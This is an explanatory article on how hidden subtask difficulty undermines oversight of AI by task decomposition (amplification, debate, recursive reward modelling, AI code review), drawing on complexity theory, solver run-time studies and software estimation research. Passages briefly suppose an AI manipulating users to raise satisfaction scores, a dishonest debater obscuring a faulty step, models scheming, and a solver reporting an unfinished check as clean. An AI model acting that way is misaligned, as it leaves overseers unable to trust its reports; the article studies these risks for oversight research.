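# Hidden subtask difficulty in oversight by task decomposition

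## Supervising AI by splitting tasks into parts

Oversight by task decomposition is a way of supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too technical for one person to check. An overseer, the person or trusted process that judges or rewards the work, splits the task into subtasks and gives each one to a solver, which may be a person or another AI model. The overseer then combines the solvers' answers into an answer to the whole task. Splitting subtasks further produces a task tree, whose leaves are the subtasks that nobody splits. The method works only if the leaves are manageable. A subtask has hidden difficulty if nobody can reliably tell from its description how hard it is before attempting it, so an overseer can build a whole tree that depends on a leaf no one can handle.

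Code review is a familiar case. In many software companies, a programmer who wants to change the shared code submits a pull request, a bundle of proposed edits, and a colleague reads it before it goes in. This works well for forty lines. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that once programmers at the business-software company Salesforce were writing with AI tools, the volume of code rose by about 30%, and pull requests regularly grew past 20 files and 1,000 changed lines. The time people spent on the largest pull requests, which should take the longest to review, levelled off or even fell. Appajodu and Boyapati take this as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with the changes.

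A reviewer in that position can approve the change on trust or split it into parts. Salesforce built a system that groups edits by purpose, so that the reviewer sees a change to the server together with the matching change to the screen. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of AI agents that search a pull request for bugs in parallel, filter out false alarms and rank the remaining bugs, with more agents for larger changes. A person still decides whether to approve. The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* reports that the share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that the agents flag problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines. These figures don't measure how often an agent looked at its piece, failed to understand it and reported nothing.

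A second reason to split tasks is that training a model requires some signal of how well it is doing. Games have scores, and people can judge the results of many everyday tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which one person can neither do nor judge. Waiting years to see how the economy grew is too slow. Rewarding something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, can encourage the system to manipulate the users. The paper instead proposes splitting the task into pieces small enough for people to judge and combining those judgements into a training signal.

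### Factored cognition

Factored cognition means solving a problem by dividing the thinking into small, mostly self-contained tasks. Workers answer parts of a hard question, generally without seeing the whole question, and someone combines their answers.

The research organisation Ought introduced the idea in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment about the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. The person can look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but probably can't explain a branch of physics they have never encountered. The thought experiment then allows the person to delegate up to 100 tasks during those 15 minutes to copies of themselves, equally capable and motivated. Each copy also has 15 minutes of subjective time but runs so fast that its answer seems to arrive at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. In the next step, every copy gets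 100 copies of its own, and so on.

Total thinking time grows quickly with each layer of helpers. One layer of 100 helpers adds 25 hours. A second layer brings the totals to 10,100 helpers and 2,525 added hours. A third brings them to just over a million helpers and about 252,500 hours, or some 126 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. But nobody in the tree, including the person at the top, has thought about anything for more than 15 minutes. A problem that takes one mind three weeks of immersion is no easier for a million minds with 15 minutes each, unless someone finds a way to divide it.

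The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard questions can be answered through small steps that a person can follow. In the informal version in Rafael Harth's *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, every question splits into easier subquestions whose answers settle the original. The hope is that repeated splitting ends in questions a smart human can answer in 15 minutes. Harth points out that if questions at even one level of difficulty can't be split into anything easier, progress may stop at that level. Even when a good split exists, the person may not be clever enough to find it.

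The standard objection is that intuition does not seem to work as a sequence of small steps. The essay *Intuition* quotes the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who gives the example of the mathematician Ramanujan. Ramanujan could hear a very hard problem, ask himself what form the answer should take, and have the answer. The essay denies that intuition is a special faculty, but this does not remove the difficulty, because on this view nearly all thinking runs through steps that the thinker cannot inspect. An expert has built up a stock of such steps over thousands of hours, while a scheme made of short tasks has to rely on whatever stock its workers bring. This seems right, but it matters most for problems that need new expertise, and much less for something like a large pull request, where most of the pieces call for skills that reviewers already have.

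### Three ways to train on the pieces

Factored cognition is a way of organising work and does not specify how to train an AI system with it. Three proposals for how to do this appeared in 2018. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI proposed debate in May; Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification in October; and Jan Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling in November. Ought studied empirically whether people can work this way. Harth added a more mathematical treatment and distinguished it from Ought's work in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020).

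Amplification lets an overseer answer harder questions by delegating subquestions to copies of a model. The overseer asks up to a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before choosing the next, then uses the answers to compose a response to the original question. Distillation then trains the model to give that final response without the intermediate steps, and the improved model becomes the assistant for the next round.

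At the start, the model answers at random. The overseer can answer some questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. The overseer can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones the model can handle, and the model learns those answers too. Each round carries out only one level of splitting, but if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the overseer. Christiano and colleagues do not require the teamwork to be efficient, because the model can learn from ten copies working together if they do 10% better than one copy.

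They tested the method on five puzzles. One involves a permutation σ, a fixed rule for shuffling up to 64 items, and asks where item x ends up after many shuffles. The split uses the identity

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

To find where an item lands after 32 shuffles, the model can find where it lands after 16, then where an item starting from that position lands after 16 more. On all five puzzles, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. These results are real evidence about training but reveal very little about difficulty, because a hand-written program did the splitting and the number of shuffles shows how hard each part will be. Christiano and colleagues concede that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world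 tasks.

**Recursive reward modelling.** A reward model learns from people's feedback to score an AI system's behaviour, and the system then trains to earn high scores. This fails when people cannot judge the behaviour. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) therefore train assistants to help with the judging, and repeat the step for each stronger system. The user delegates parts of the evaluation of a new system's output to the previous, narrower system, and relies on its assessments when giving the feedback that trains the new system's reward model.

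One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To avoid having to read a whole novel for every training signal, the user relies on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the book. The scheme works only if the jobs are simpler at every step, and it assumes more broadly that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The user's list of jobs also has to be complete, since the new agent may develop any unchecked aspect in an undesirable way.

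Work on code offers some support for the assumption. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to write critiques that help people evaluate model-written code, which is roughly the first step of the recursion. OpenAI now uses an automated reviewer to read every internal pull request. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave this reviewer a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, and it still caught a large share of the severe bugs in their test set. But the test set contained only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not show whether the reviewer catches bugs that are hard to find. Performance also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code as the budget shrank, and overseers will increasingly have to judge model-written code.

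**Debate.** Two models each answer a question and argue about their answers, and a judge rewards the winner in a zero-sum game. The judge leaves it to the debaters to find whatever matters most through argument and rebuttal. The debate produces one line of argument, often short, that ends in a statement the judge can assess. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and treats whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

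Counting primes shows how a judge can settle a question by following one line of argument instead of checking a huge tree of them. Suppose the judge can add and can test a single number for primality, but cannot count all the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, which must add up to it. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts is false too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half again. After about n rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests it. More generally, Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with modest computing power could in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, so no subtask is too hard for them.

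Debate suits the large pull request fairly well. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model writes the code and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company is running a different version. A person can then look up the version number and reward the right side without understanding the pull request. This assumes that the attacker can find the faulty step, but a dishonest debater may be able to arrange an argument so that nobody can find it.

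An overseer also sees different parts of the tree in amplification and in debate. According to Harth, each amplification step covers a question and its immediate subquestions, while each debate follows a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom. An overseer using amplification therefore has to work out how to split the question, and needs every subanswer that the final answer depends on. A debate judge only needs the last statement to be checkable, but trusts the debaters to have followed the right path.

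### What the schemes need from the parts

For all their differences, the schemes ask the same things of a subtask:

1. Some available solver can do it.
2. Doing it fits the budget of time, computation or human attention.
3. If the solver fails, somebody notices.

The first is the factored cognition hypothesis applied to a single leaf. The second is easy to overlook because the budgets tend to be built into the rules: 15 minutes and 100 helpers for Ought, a fixed number of subquestions in amplification, a limit on the number of statements in a debate. The third acts as a check on the other two. For example, one of Christiano and colleagues' puzzles asks for the shortest route between two points in a network. When a copy of the model proposes a first stop, the program checks that the stop is next to the starting point, which takes almost no computation, and returns a question mark instead of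 a distance if it isn't. No equivalent check exists for whether an assistant has misjudged the characters in a novel, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether a narrower system's mistakes grow or shrink as it helps to train the next.

Recent work has not closed these gaps. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls decomposition a core strategy for supervising stronger systems but says such schemes have had limited empirical validation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that existing protocols assume one person can judge every subtask clearly and correctly. Experts will continue to disagree on some subtasks, such as judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is scheming (hiding its real aims). Splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how far this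 holds for AI alignment research.

Hidden difficulty threatens all three requirements. Suppose one leaf of the pull request reads "confirm that two users saving at the same moment cannot overwrite each other's work". Its one-line description looks much like the others on the list, but the check might take ten minutes or two weeks, or require more skill than the solver has. A solver who keeps working past the deadline exceeds the budget. If the solver instead stops at the deadline and reports that no problem turned up, the report looks the same as one from a finished check, and the overseer includes it in the verdict with the rest.

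## Why a subtask's difficulty can stay unknown until someone tries it

A subtask can be hard in at least three ways. It may take a lot of time, computation or money. It may be beyond a particular solver's ability, however long that solver works. Or its answer may be hard to check, so the overseer can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

A subtask can be difficult because it takes a long time, because the solver lacks the knowledge to do it, or because the overseer can't check the result, and any of these can happen without the others. Suppose one file in the pull request contains a comment in Finnish that the overseer needs translated into English. A Finnish speaker can do it in a minute, but a solver who knows no Finnish won't manage it in an afternoon, and an overseer who knows no Finnish can't check either one's work. Fitting a school's lessons into a weekly timetable may take a computer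 days, but a program that tries every arrangement will eventually finish, and a clerk can check the timetable in minutes by looking for teachers who have to be in two rooms at once. If no timetable works, though, the solver can only report that none exists, and the clerk has no similarly quick way to check that. So when the overseer assigns a subtask, they may not know whether they will be able to check the result, because that can depend on the answer.

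Effort also depends on who is doing the work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight AI models four times each on 500 software faults that experts had sorted by how long a professional programmer would need to fix them. They measured effort in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Faults rated slower to fix tended to use more tokens, but the rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. About 7% of the faults rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average fault rated over an hour, and 11% of those rated over an hour used fewer than the average fault rated under 15 minutes. An overseer who splits a task into pieces that would be quick for a person can therefore badly misjudge how much effort some of them will take a model.

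### Harth on hiding complexity

Harth defines a subproblem as a piece of thinking with a short solution, where the solution is only the information that matters for the larger problem. If a chess player looking for the best next move thought about the position for an hour, she would end up with a mass of half-connected ideas that she couldn't summarise briefly. By contrast, working out how good one particular bishop move is might take just as long, but all she needs from it may be the verdict that the move loses. For Harth, the best decomposition hides the most complexity from whoever uses the answers.

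Harth's analogy is a program of 900,000 lines that three teams build in parts of 300,000 lines each. Each team needs to know how its part connects to the other two but can ignore almost everything inside them. Harth concedes that real projects seldom divide this cleanly and that finding the division is part of the work. In factored cognition the need for short solutions is stricter, because the helpers remember nothing between requests and can send back only short messages. The person making a request therefore can't tell a helper to keep making progress, and has to ask for something whose answer fits in a short message.

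Subtask answers don't always need to be short, because two helpers could each return a very long string of symbols that the person only has to combine symbol by symbol. Harth replied to this objection that each helper could instead compute half of the combined string, which makes both answers shorter. But computing half of the combined string may be harder than computing one of the original strings, and the person couldn't tell this from the length of the request or the reply.

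This applies well beyond the strings example. Delegation saves the overseer's attention because the overseer doesn't have to follow the work, but that also hides how much work there was. An answer like "The move loses" looks the same whether it took ten seconds or ten hours to establish. One of Harth's readers made a related complaint about the software analogy, that a company starting a project knows what the product has to do but doesn't know that the job will take 900,000 lines. The overseer could ask each solver for a full account of the work, but reading it would take up the attention that delegating was meant to save.

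Harth compares three mathematical problems to show that a problem's wording can reveal little about its difficulty. The first asks for 1/(a + bi) in the form c + di, which a student who knows the trick can do in a line. The second, from linear algebra, asks for a proof that no operator T on a seven-dimensional real space makes T² + T + I nilpotent (equal to zero when multiplied by itself enough times). The proof is only a few lines long, though the problem sounds forbidding. The third asks whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 270 years when Harth wrote. It has the plainest wording of the three, and a mathematician would recognise it as very hard because of the record of other people's attempts.

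### What theory rules out

Even an exact description of a subtask may not let an overseer work out its difficulty. Programs are about as exact as descriptions of work can be, but there is no general way to predict whether they will finish. Determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If someone had a perfect predictor, they could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is that it stops, and stopping if the prediction is that it loops. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

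Overseers care more about whether a program will finish by a deadline than whether it will ever finish, and they can find out by running it for the permitted time. But running the program is the attempt itself, and a forecast is useful only if it takes much less computation than the attempt. Turing's argument about the halting problem also shows that no predictor can be both always right and much faster than the programs it assesses. A program could run such a predictor on itself and, with most of its time left, do the opposite of what was predicted, either by finishing before the deadline or by overrunning it.

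A similar result holds for mathematical proofs. Peccatte (1998), in *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, reproduces a 1983 note by the mathematician Joel Spencer, which shows that for any computable function F, however fast it grows, some theorems have no proof shorter than F(n), where n is the number of symbols in the theorem. If every theorem of length n had a proof no longer than F(n), a computer could determine whether a statement was a theorem by checking every text up to that length. This could take extremely long, but it would always finish with the right answer. No procedure can do that for systems such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, so no such F exists for them. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) gives the corresponding result for plain predicate logic, whose theorems are true by their logical form alone. There are exceptions,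 because some limited systems do have a decision procedure. Spencer mentions the first-order theory of finite fields.

Taken alone, these theorems give someone dividing up a pull request little reason to worry. They guarantee that any general method fails somewhere, but the failure may be nowhere near any task that people care about. Spencer notes that the theorem with the monstrous proof may itself be monstrously long. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that a fast method settles the halting problem for almost all programs on one standard model of a computer, in the sense that the share it covers approaches 100% as programs get larger. This result offers limited reassurance about subtasks, because the proof relies on the fact that a randomly chosen program on that model almost always runs off the end of its storage tape, and subtasks are not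 chosen at random.

Programs written for a purpose are a better test. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked several AI models to judge whether each of 2,328 programs stops on every input. The programs came from a competition for software-checking tools, some artificial and some taken from real software. On a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 on the programs that always stop and 0.97 on those that may not. Good predictions are evidently often possible despite the impossibility theorem, although accuracy fell as the programs got longer.

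Checking the answers was harder. When a model judged that a program could run forever, it also had to supply a witness, a map of an endless path through the program that a separate tool could verify. GPT-5 supplied a valid witness for only 41% of the cases it had judged correctly. The failed witnesses were in the right format, but the paths they described were invalid. An overseer who relied on the tool couldn't have told the other 59% from wrong answers, even though GPT-5 was clearly able to judge the programs.

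### Run times of search programs

Researchers can measure hidden difficulty quite precisely in search programs, because they can run the same program on the same problem thousands of times. Many programs for timetabling, planning and circuit design backtrack. They fill in one value at a time and, when they reach a contradiction, return to an earlier choice and change it. When several choices look about equally good, they can pick one at random. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran such programs up to 10,000 times on a single problem, changing only the random seed that determines those picks.

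One problem was to complete an 11 × 11 grid, already 30% full, so that each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% still hadn't finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% hadn't found a solution after 1,000,000, though one existed and they would all have found it eventually.

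Gomes and colleagues describe these run times as heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are common enough to dominate totals and averages. In the tail, the chance that a run needs more than x backtracks follows

P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α), with 0 < α < 2.

The smaller α is, the more slowly the tail thins out. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and a sample's average never settles, no matter how many runs it includes. Estimates of α ranged from 0.10 to 0.67 across eight combinations of program and problem. The true averages are finite because a finite problem has only finitely many arrangements to try, but Gomes and colleagues point out that runs hardly ever get near that limit in practice.

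For the timetable, α was about 0.22, so by the formula, a run that has already lasted a long time has about a 60% chance of reaching ten times its current length. The longer a run has lasted, the longer it probably still has to go, whereas with most jobs an hour of work brings the end roughly an hour closer.

Gomes and colleagues suggest that run times vary because a few choices matter far more than the rest. Once a scheduler has placed the critical lessons, the others are easy to place. A lucky run settles the critical lessons first, while an unlucky one makes a bad choice early and then searches an enormous number of arrangements of the unimportant lessons, none of which can work. Researchers had already noticed that some problems were exceptionally hard for a given program, but a little randomness turned out to let the same program solve them quickly on some runs, so the difficulty came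 from the combination of problem and method. Even with complete descriptions of both the problem and the program, an overseer still wouldn't know how long the next run would take.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to people and AI models. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails in problems without a solution, in some easy problems, or in a program that makes small local changes instead of backtracking. Restarting a stuck run with a new seed also largely removes the tail. AI agents look much steadier too. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs on the same fault typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though it could cost up to 30 times as much. However, this comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because a complete backtracking program stops only when it has found a solution or ruled one out, while an agent can stop at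 any time and submit something wrong.

There is also good evidence that difficulty can sometimes be predicted in advance. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) tested whether statistical models could forecast how long a program would take on a new problem. The researchers collected run times for 11 programs on 35 families of problems in logic, route planning and optimisation, and described each problem by dozens of measurable features, such as how many constraints each variable appears in. They trained the models on some of the problems and tested them on the rest. For Minisat, a widely used logic solver, run times on competition problems varied by a factor of almost a million, and the best model was typically off by a factor of less than three.

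The accuracy of the forecast depended heavily on the choice of features. On a set of hardware-verification problems, a forecast from the number of variables and constraints alone was typically wrong by a factor of about 13. Using features that took an average of 11 seconds to compute reduced the typical error to less than a factor of 2. Minisat took about 14 minutes on average on these problems. An overseer who judges subtasks by their size may be ignoring information that takes little computing time to get.

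But the forecasts depended on a long record of the same program working on similar problems, and an overseer who divides a new kind of task in a new way has no such record. Even with a record, the forecasts were less accurate when the problems were mixed. On a large and varied set of problems, the best model's forecasts for the commercial optimiser Gurobi were off by a factor of about 15.

The two sets of findings are compatible, since Hutter and colleagues predicted differences between problems, while Gomes and colleagues measured differences between runs on one problem. *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions* (2017) connects them by forecasting the full spread of run times for a new problem without running the program. An overseer with such a forecast might know that one run in twenty will overrun badly, but not whether the next run will.

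### What thinking and trying can settle

Sometimes a reviewer can work out how hard a subtask is without attempting it. For example, one leaf of the pull request is to check whether two users saving at the same moment can overwrite each other's work. A reviewer who looks up which database the code uses might find that it already prevents this, so the check would take only ten minutes. The line between thinking and trying isn't sharp, though. Some of the most useful features in the work of Hutter and colleagues came from running a solver on the problem for two seconds and recording its progress.

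Some uncertainty about a subtask's difficulty goes away only when someone does the work. Bai and colleagues let models inspect the code before forecasting their own token use, and the forecasts still had a correlation of 0.39 at best with actual use. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, tested how much a trial run improves forecasts, using 2,700 runs of one model on five coding tasks. Predicting the cost of a new task from the other four gave a typical error of 161%. A single trial run, costing 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, and ten trials reduced it to 25%. However, each trial was a full run at the model's lowest effort setting, so the forecaster learned what the task costs by having the model do it. The model also solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the experiment provides a lot of evidence about effort but almost none about tasks the model can't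 solve. An attempt can also provide information before it finishes. *TokenCast* (2026) revises its forecast of the remaining cost while the agent is still working.

Even an attempt can leave some of a subtask's difficulty unknown. Hutter and colleagues stopped any run that reached an hour, and learned only that those problems take longer than that. Waiting longer doesn't always help because, as the technical report *CWM* (2025) on a coding model notes, no finite run can show that a program will never stop. One solver's failure doesn't show that another would fail, or even that the same solver would fail with a different seed. A finished attempt can also leave the overseer uncertain if there is nothing to check the answer against, as when the simultaneous-saves check finds no fault.

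## What software and time estimation research found about splitting work

Software companies often have to quote a price before writing the code, so it matters to them whether splitting a job shows how big it is. In bottom-up estimation, a team divides the project into activities, estimates each one and adds up the results. In top-down estimation, the team judges the project as a whole, usually by comparing it with its past projects. If splitting work exposes its difficulty, bottom-up estimates should be more accurate, and estimators should have a better idea of how wrong they might be.

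### Seven teams and two projects

*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) compared the two methods at the Norwegian branch of an international IT consultancy. Seven teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers, estimated the effort for two real projects they knew nothing about. Each team estimated one project bottom-up and the other top-down. The company had just finished one of the projects and was a few weeks from finishing the other. The teams worked from written requirements of 11 and 14 pages and, much like an overseer who hands out subtasks, didn't know which colleagues would do the work.

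The larger project took 1,340 hours. Bottom-up estimates for it were off by 23% on average, and top-down estimates by 45%. For the smaller project, which took 766 hours, bottom-up estimates were off by 31% on average, and top-down estimates by 55%.

Both methods gave totals that were too high on average, so splitting did not help by correcting excessive optimism. For the larger project, the two averages were almost identical, at 1,406 and 1,413 hours, but the top-down estimates ranged from 540 to 2,200 hours and the bottom-up estimates from 1,054 to 1,920.

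Jørgensen attributes much of the difference to memory. Two of the teams working top-down remembered a similar project and how many hours it had taken, and their estimates were each off by only 12%. The other five were off by about 67% on average. Few people could recall a similar whole project, but most had built a user screen or a report before. If this explanation is right, splitting helps when it turns an unfamiliar job into familiar pieces. An overseer who divides a new kind of task may end up with pieces that are as unfamiliar as the whole.

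Even with familiar pieces, the estimates could be rough. In one recorded discussion, a project manager proposed 40 hours for programming eight user screens. The developer thought each screen needed a day, maybe two. They multiplied 14 hours by eight and got 112. When the manager asked whether that was realistic, the developer said it depended on how complex the screens were, and they settled on 100. The same team's bottom-up estimate for the project was 760 hours, and the project took 766. An accurate total is weak evidence that anyone knew how hard each part was, since errors in different parts can cancel out.

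The teams also gave a minimum and a maximum for each project, with the probability that the true effort would fall between them. These probabilities averaged 86% under both methods, but the true effort fell within only three of the seven intervals (43%) for each method. The bottom-up teams made better estimates, but their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcome occurs, was just as poor as that of the other teams.

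Teams did no better when at least one member claimed to know very well how to build the system. Their intervals were much narrower, and only one in four contained the true effort, compared with five of the other ten estimates. Jørgensen suggests that knowing how to do a task may differ from knowing how much effort it will take. If so, an overseer can't simply ask the most expert solver which subtasks will be difficult.

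The study produced only fourteen estimates, three or four for each combination of project and method, and Jørgensen ran no significance tests. The bottom-up teams had about 90 minutes to discuss their estimates, and the top-down teams had about 60. All the participants had estimated bottom-up before, but most were not used to working top-down. The two earlier studies Jørgensen found were no more conclusive. Moløkken found that professionals who estimated bottom-up were more optimistic and less accurate, while Connolly and Dean found that splitting improved accuracy in one experiment but not in another. The percentages may therefore not carry over to other companies. The explanation about memory seems better supported, because it fits both the recorded discussions and the pattern of errors.

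### When separate estimates add up to more than the whole

People often underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has overrun before. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Splitting a task into subtasks tends to raise the estimate, which is known as the segmentation effect. In three experiments, people allocated significantly more time in total when they considered each subtask separately than when they considered the task as a whole. Rounding each small answer up to a convenient number probably doesn't explain the effect, because it remained in the third experiment, where participants marked a point on a time line instead of naming a figure.

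Higher predictions are an improvement only if the original ones were too low. In an experiment with six small office jobs, such as delivering letters, making phone calls and proofreading, one group predicted a combined time for the first three jobs and separate times for the last three. A second group did the reverse. People tended to overestimate how long these jobs would take, and splitting made the predictions worse. The combined predictions were 2% and 5% too high, and the separate ones were 9% and 10% too high. In another experiment, with office work that people tended to underestimate, the combined predictions were 13% and 26% too low, while the separate ones were 0% and 8% too low.

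Splitting raised the total estimates whether or not the work was harder than it looked. The segmentation effect therefore works like a fixed correction. It can offset a known tendency to underestimate, but it doesn't show an overseer which subtask is hard. If the overseer doesn't know which way the original estimates err, they can't tell whether the correction helps.

The effect does not always appear. In Jørgensen's study, the bottom-up totals for the smaller project were slightly lower than the top-down ones, at 999 hours against 1,091. Jørgensen suspects that the teams forgot some activities or allowed too little for surprises. Since their estimates were too high anyway, forgetting work may have made them more accurate.

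### Forgotten parts and checklists

A bottom-up estimate leaves out any activity the estimator forgets, however large that activity turns out to be. Comparing the project with an earlier one avoids some of this problem, because the hours recorded for the earlier project already include its unexpected work. Bottom-up estimators have to anticipate such work or add a margin for it.

Reminding people what a task involves can help them estimate how long it will take. Researchers asked people how long they would need to format a document to match a printed copy, and the average prediction was eight and a half minutes. When the instructions mentioned parts of the job, such as italics and special characters, the average rose to about 13 minutes. These people still predicted a single total, so they had to think about the parts but didn't have to estimate each one. In software, estimates were 10% too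 low on average for projects that used checklists, compared with 38% for projects that didn't. Some of that gap could exist because better-run companies are more likely to use checklists.

Reminders have less effect when they cover obvious or very small parts of a job, or its last steps. Detailed planning can even make people more optimistic about when they will finish, because imagining each step may lead them to expect no delays or interruptions. Listing what might go wrong doesn't reliably correct this optimism, because people tend to disregard pessimistic scenarios when they predict completion times, even if they can describe them.

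For the pull request, a checklist might remind the overseer to ask about simultaneous saves, old data and access rights. It would be most useful for problems that earlier reviewers had recorded. A subtask that nobody thought of is a worse case of hidden difficulty than one with a misleading description, because the task tree has no leaf for it, so nobody will estimate its difficulty and no solver will report being stuck on it.

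### Cost overruns in IT projects

Small studies of estimation rarely include an extreme cost overrun. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected records of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US government agencies and the rest from firms. They could compare actual cost with the estimate for 4,677 of these projects. The median project came in on budget, but projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average, because a few cost many times more than estimated. The most extreme overrun was on a workflow customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

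Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the projects whose costs more than doubled. If x is the actual cost divided by the estimate, the fitted density is proportional to

x^(−2.3), for x > 2.

Among these projects, the chance that the ratio exceeds a given x is then

P(X > x) = (x/2)^(−1.3).

By this formula, about 41% of the projects that exceed twice their budget also exceed four times their budget, and 5% exceed twenty times their budget. The exponent to compare with those for the search programs is 1.3, because those exponents also described the chance of exceeding x. The tail for IT costs is much thinner than the one for the school timetable, where the exponent was about 0.22, but much heavier than a bell curve's. Overruns in working hours and schedules also fitted power laws, with thinner tails than cost overruns.

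The tail of large overruns contains 495 of the 4,677 projects, or about 11%. The 2022 article puts 26.5% of its observations in the tail, but a short *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that this is a share of the 1,870 projects that went over budget.

The evidence for the exact shape of the tail is weaker than the evidence that large overruns happen. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the power law against a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. A lognormal can also produce very large values, but its tail eventually thins out faster than a power law's. Their tests rejected the lognormal and did not reject the power law, and a direct comparison favoured the power law. However, that comparison included every project over budget, even those that overran only slightly, so it is weaker evidence about the far tail. An earlier study of 106 software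 projects at one company found that a lognormal described schedule overruns. For construction work, *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) also assumes lognormal delays in individual activities when it derives the delay of a whole project.

The exponent also depends on where the tail begins. When the fit starts at a ratio between 7.1 and 18.8, the density exponent drops below 2, which would mean that the average overrun is infinite. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that an average overrun for IT projects doesn't exist, which seems too strong, since their best overall fit has a finite average and, by that fit, only about 95 of the projects lie beyond 7.1. However, the data leave out cancelled projects, and firms that keep good records and agree to share them may manage their projects better than most. Both biases probably make IT projects look safer than they are.

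In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2026), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared 23 types of project and found an even heavier tail for IT. Its tail exponent was 1 or less, compared with 1.3 in the 2022 fit, and no other type's was that low. They suggest that IT is especially risky partly because so many systems are built to order and because decision-makers commit too quickly, though their data don't prove either explanation. They recommend modularity, building from parts that work largely independently, as one remedy.

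### How one part's problem can spread

The 2022 study also proposes a reason for the heavy tail that bears on splitting work. The components of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one can force changes in others, which force further changes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends less on where lightning strikes than on how many trees stand close together.

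They simulated a project with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half had no links to other components, while one was linked to 75 others and another to 25. In each of 5,000 runs, the program picked one component at random and added between 0.1 and 280 units to its cost. It then added the same amount to every component that depended on that one, directly or through other components. The total costs had a heavy tail, even though the program drew the initial overrun from a uniform distribution, which has no heavy tail.

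The simulation shows that spreading problems could produce such a tail, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the mechanism on real projects. They also set the maximum initial overrun to match the largest one in their data, and assumed that each affected component suffers the full amount. Even so, the simulation matches the data only loosely, since its power law begins at about 29 times the budget, while the real one begins at twice.

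Research on delays gives the idea some independent support. In *Activity networks determine project performance*, Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022) studied 77 real projects with combined budgets of more than $10 billion. Project managers usually watch the critical path, the chain of activities that must finish on time for the whole project to finish on time. Vazquez and colleagues found that delays spread through the wider network of activities, roughly as a mathematical model of spreading in networks predicts. Their evidence is about delays rather than cost.

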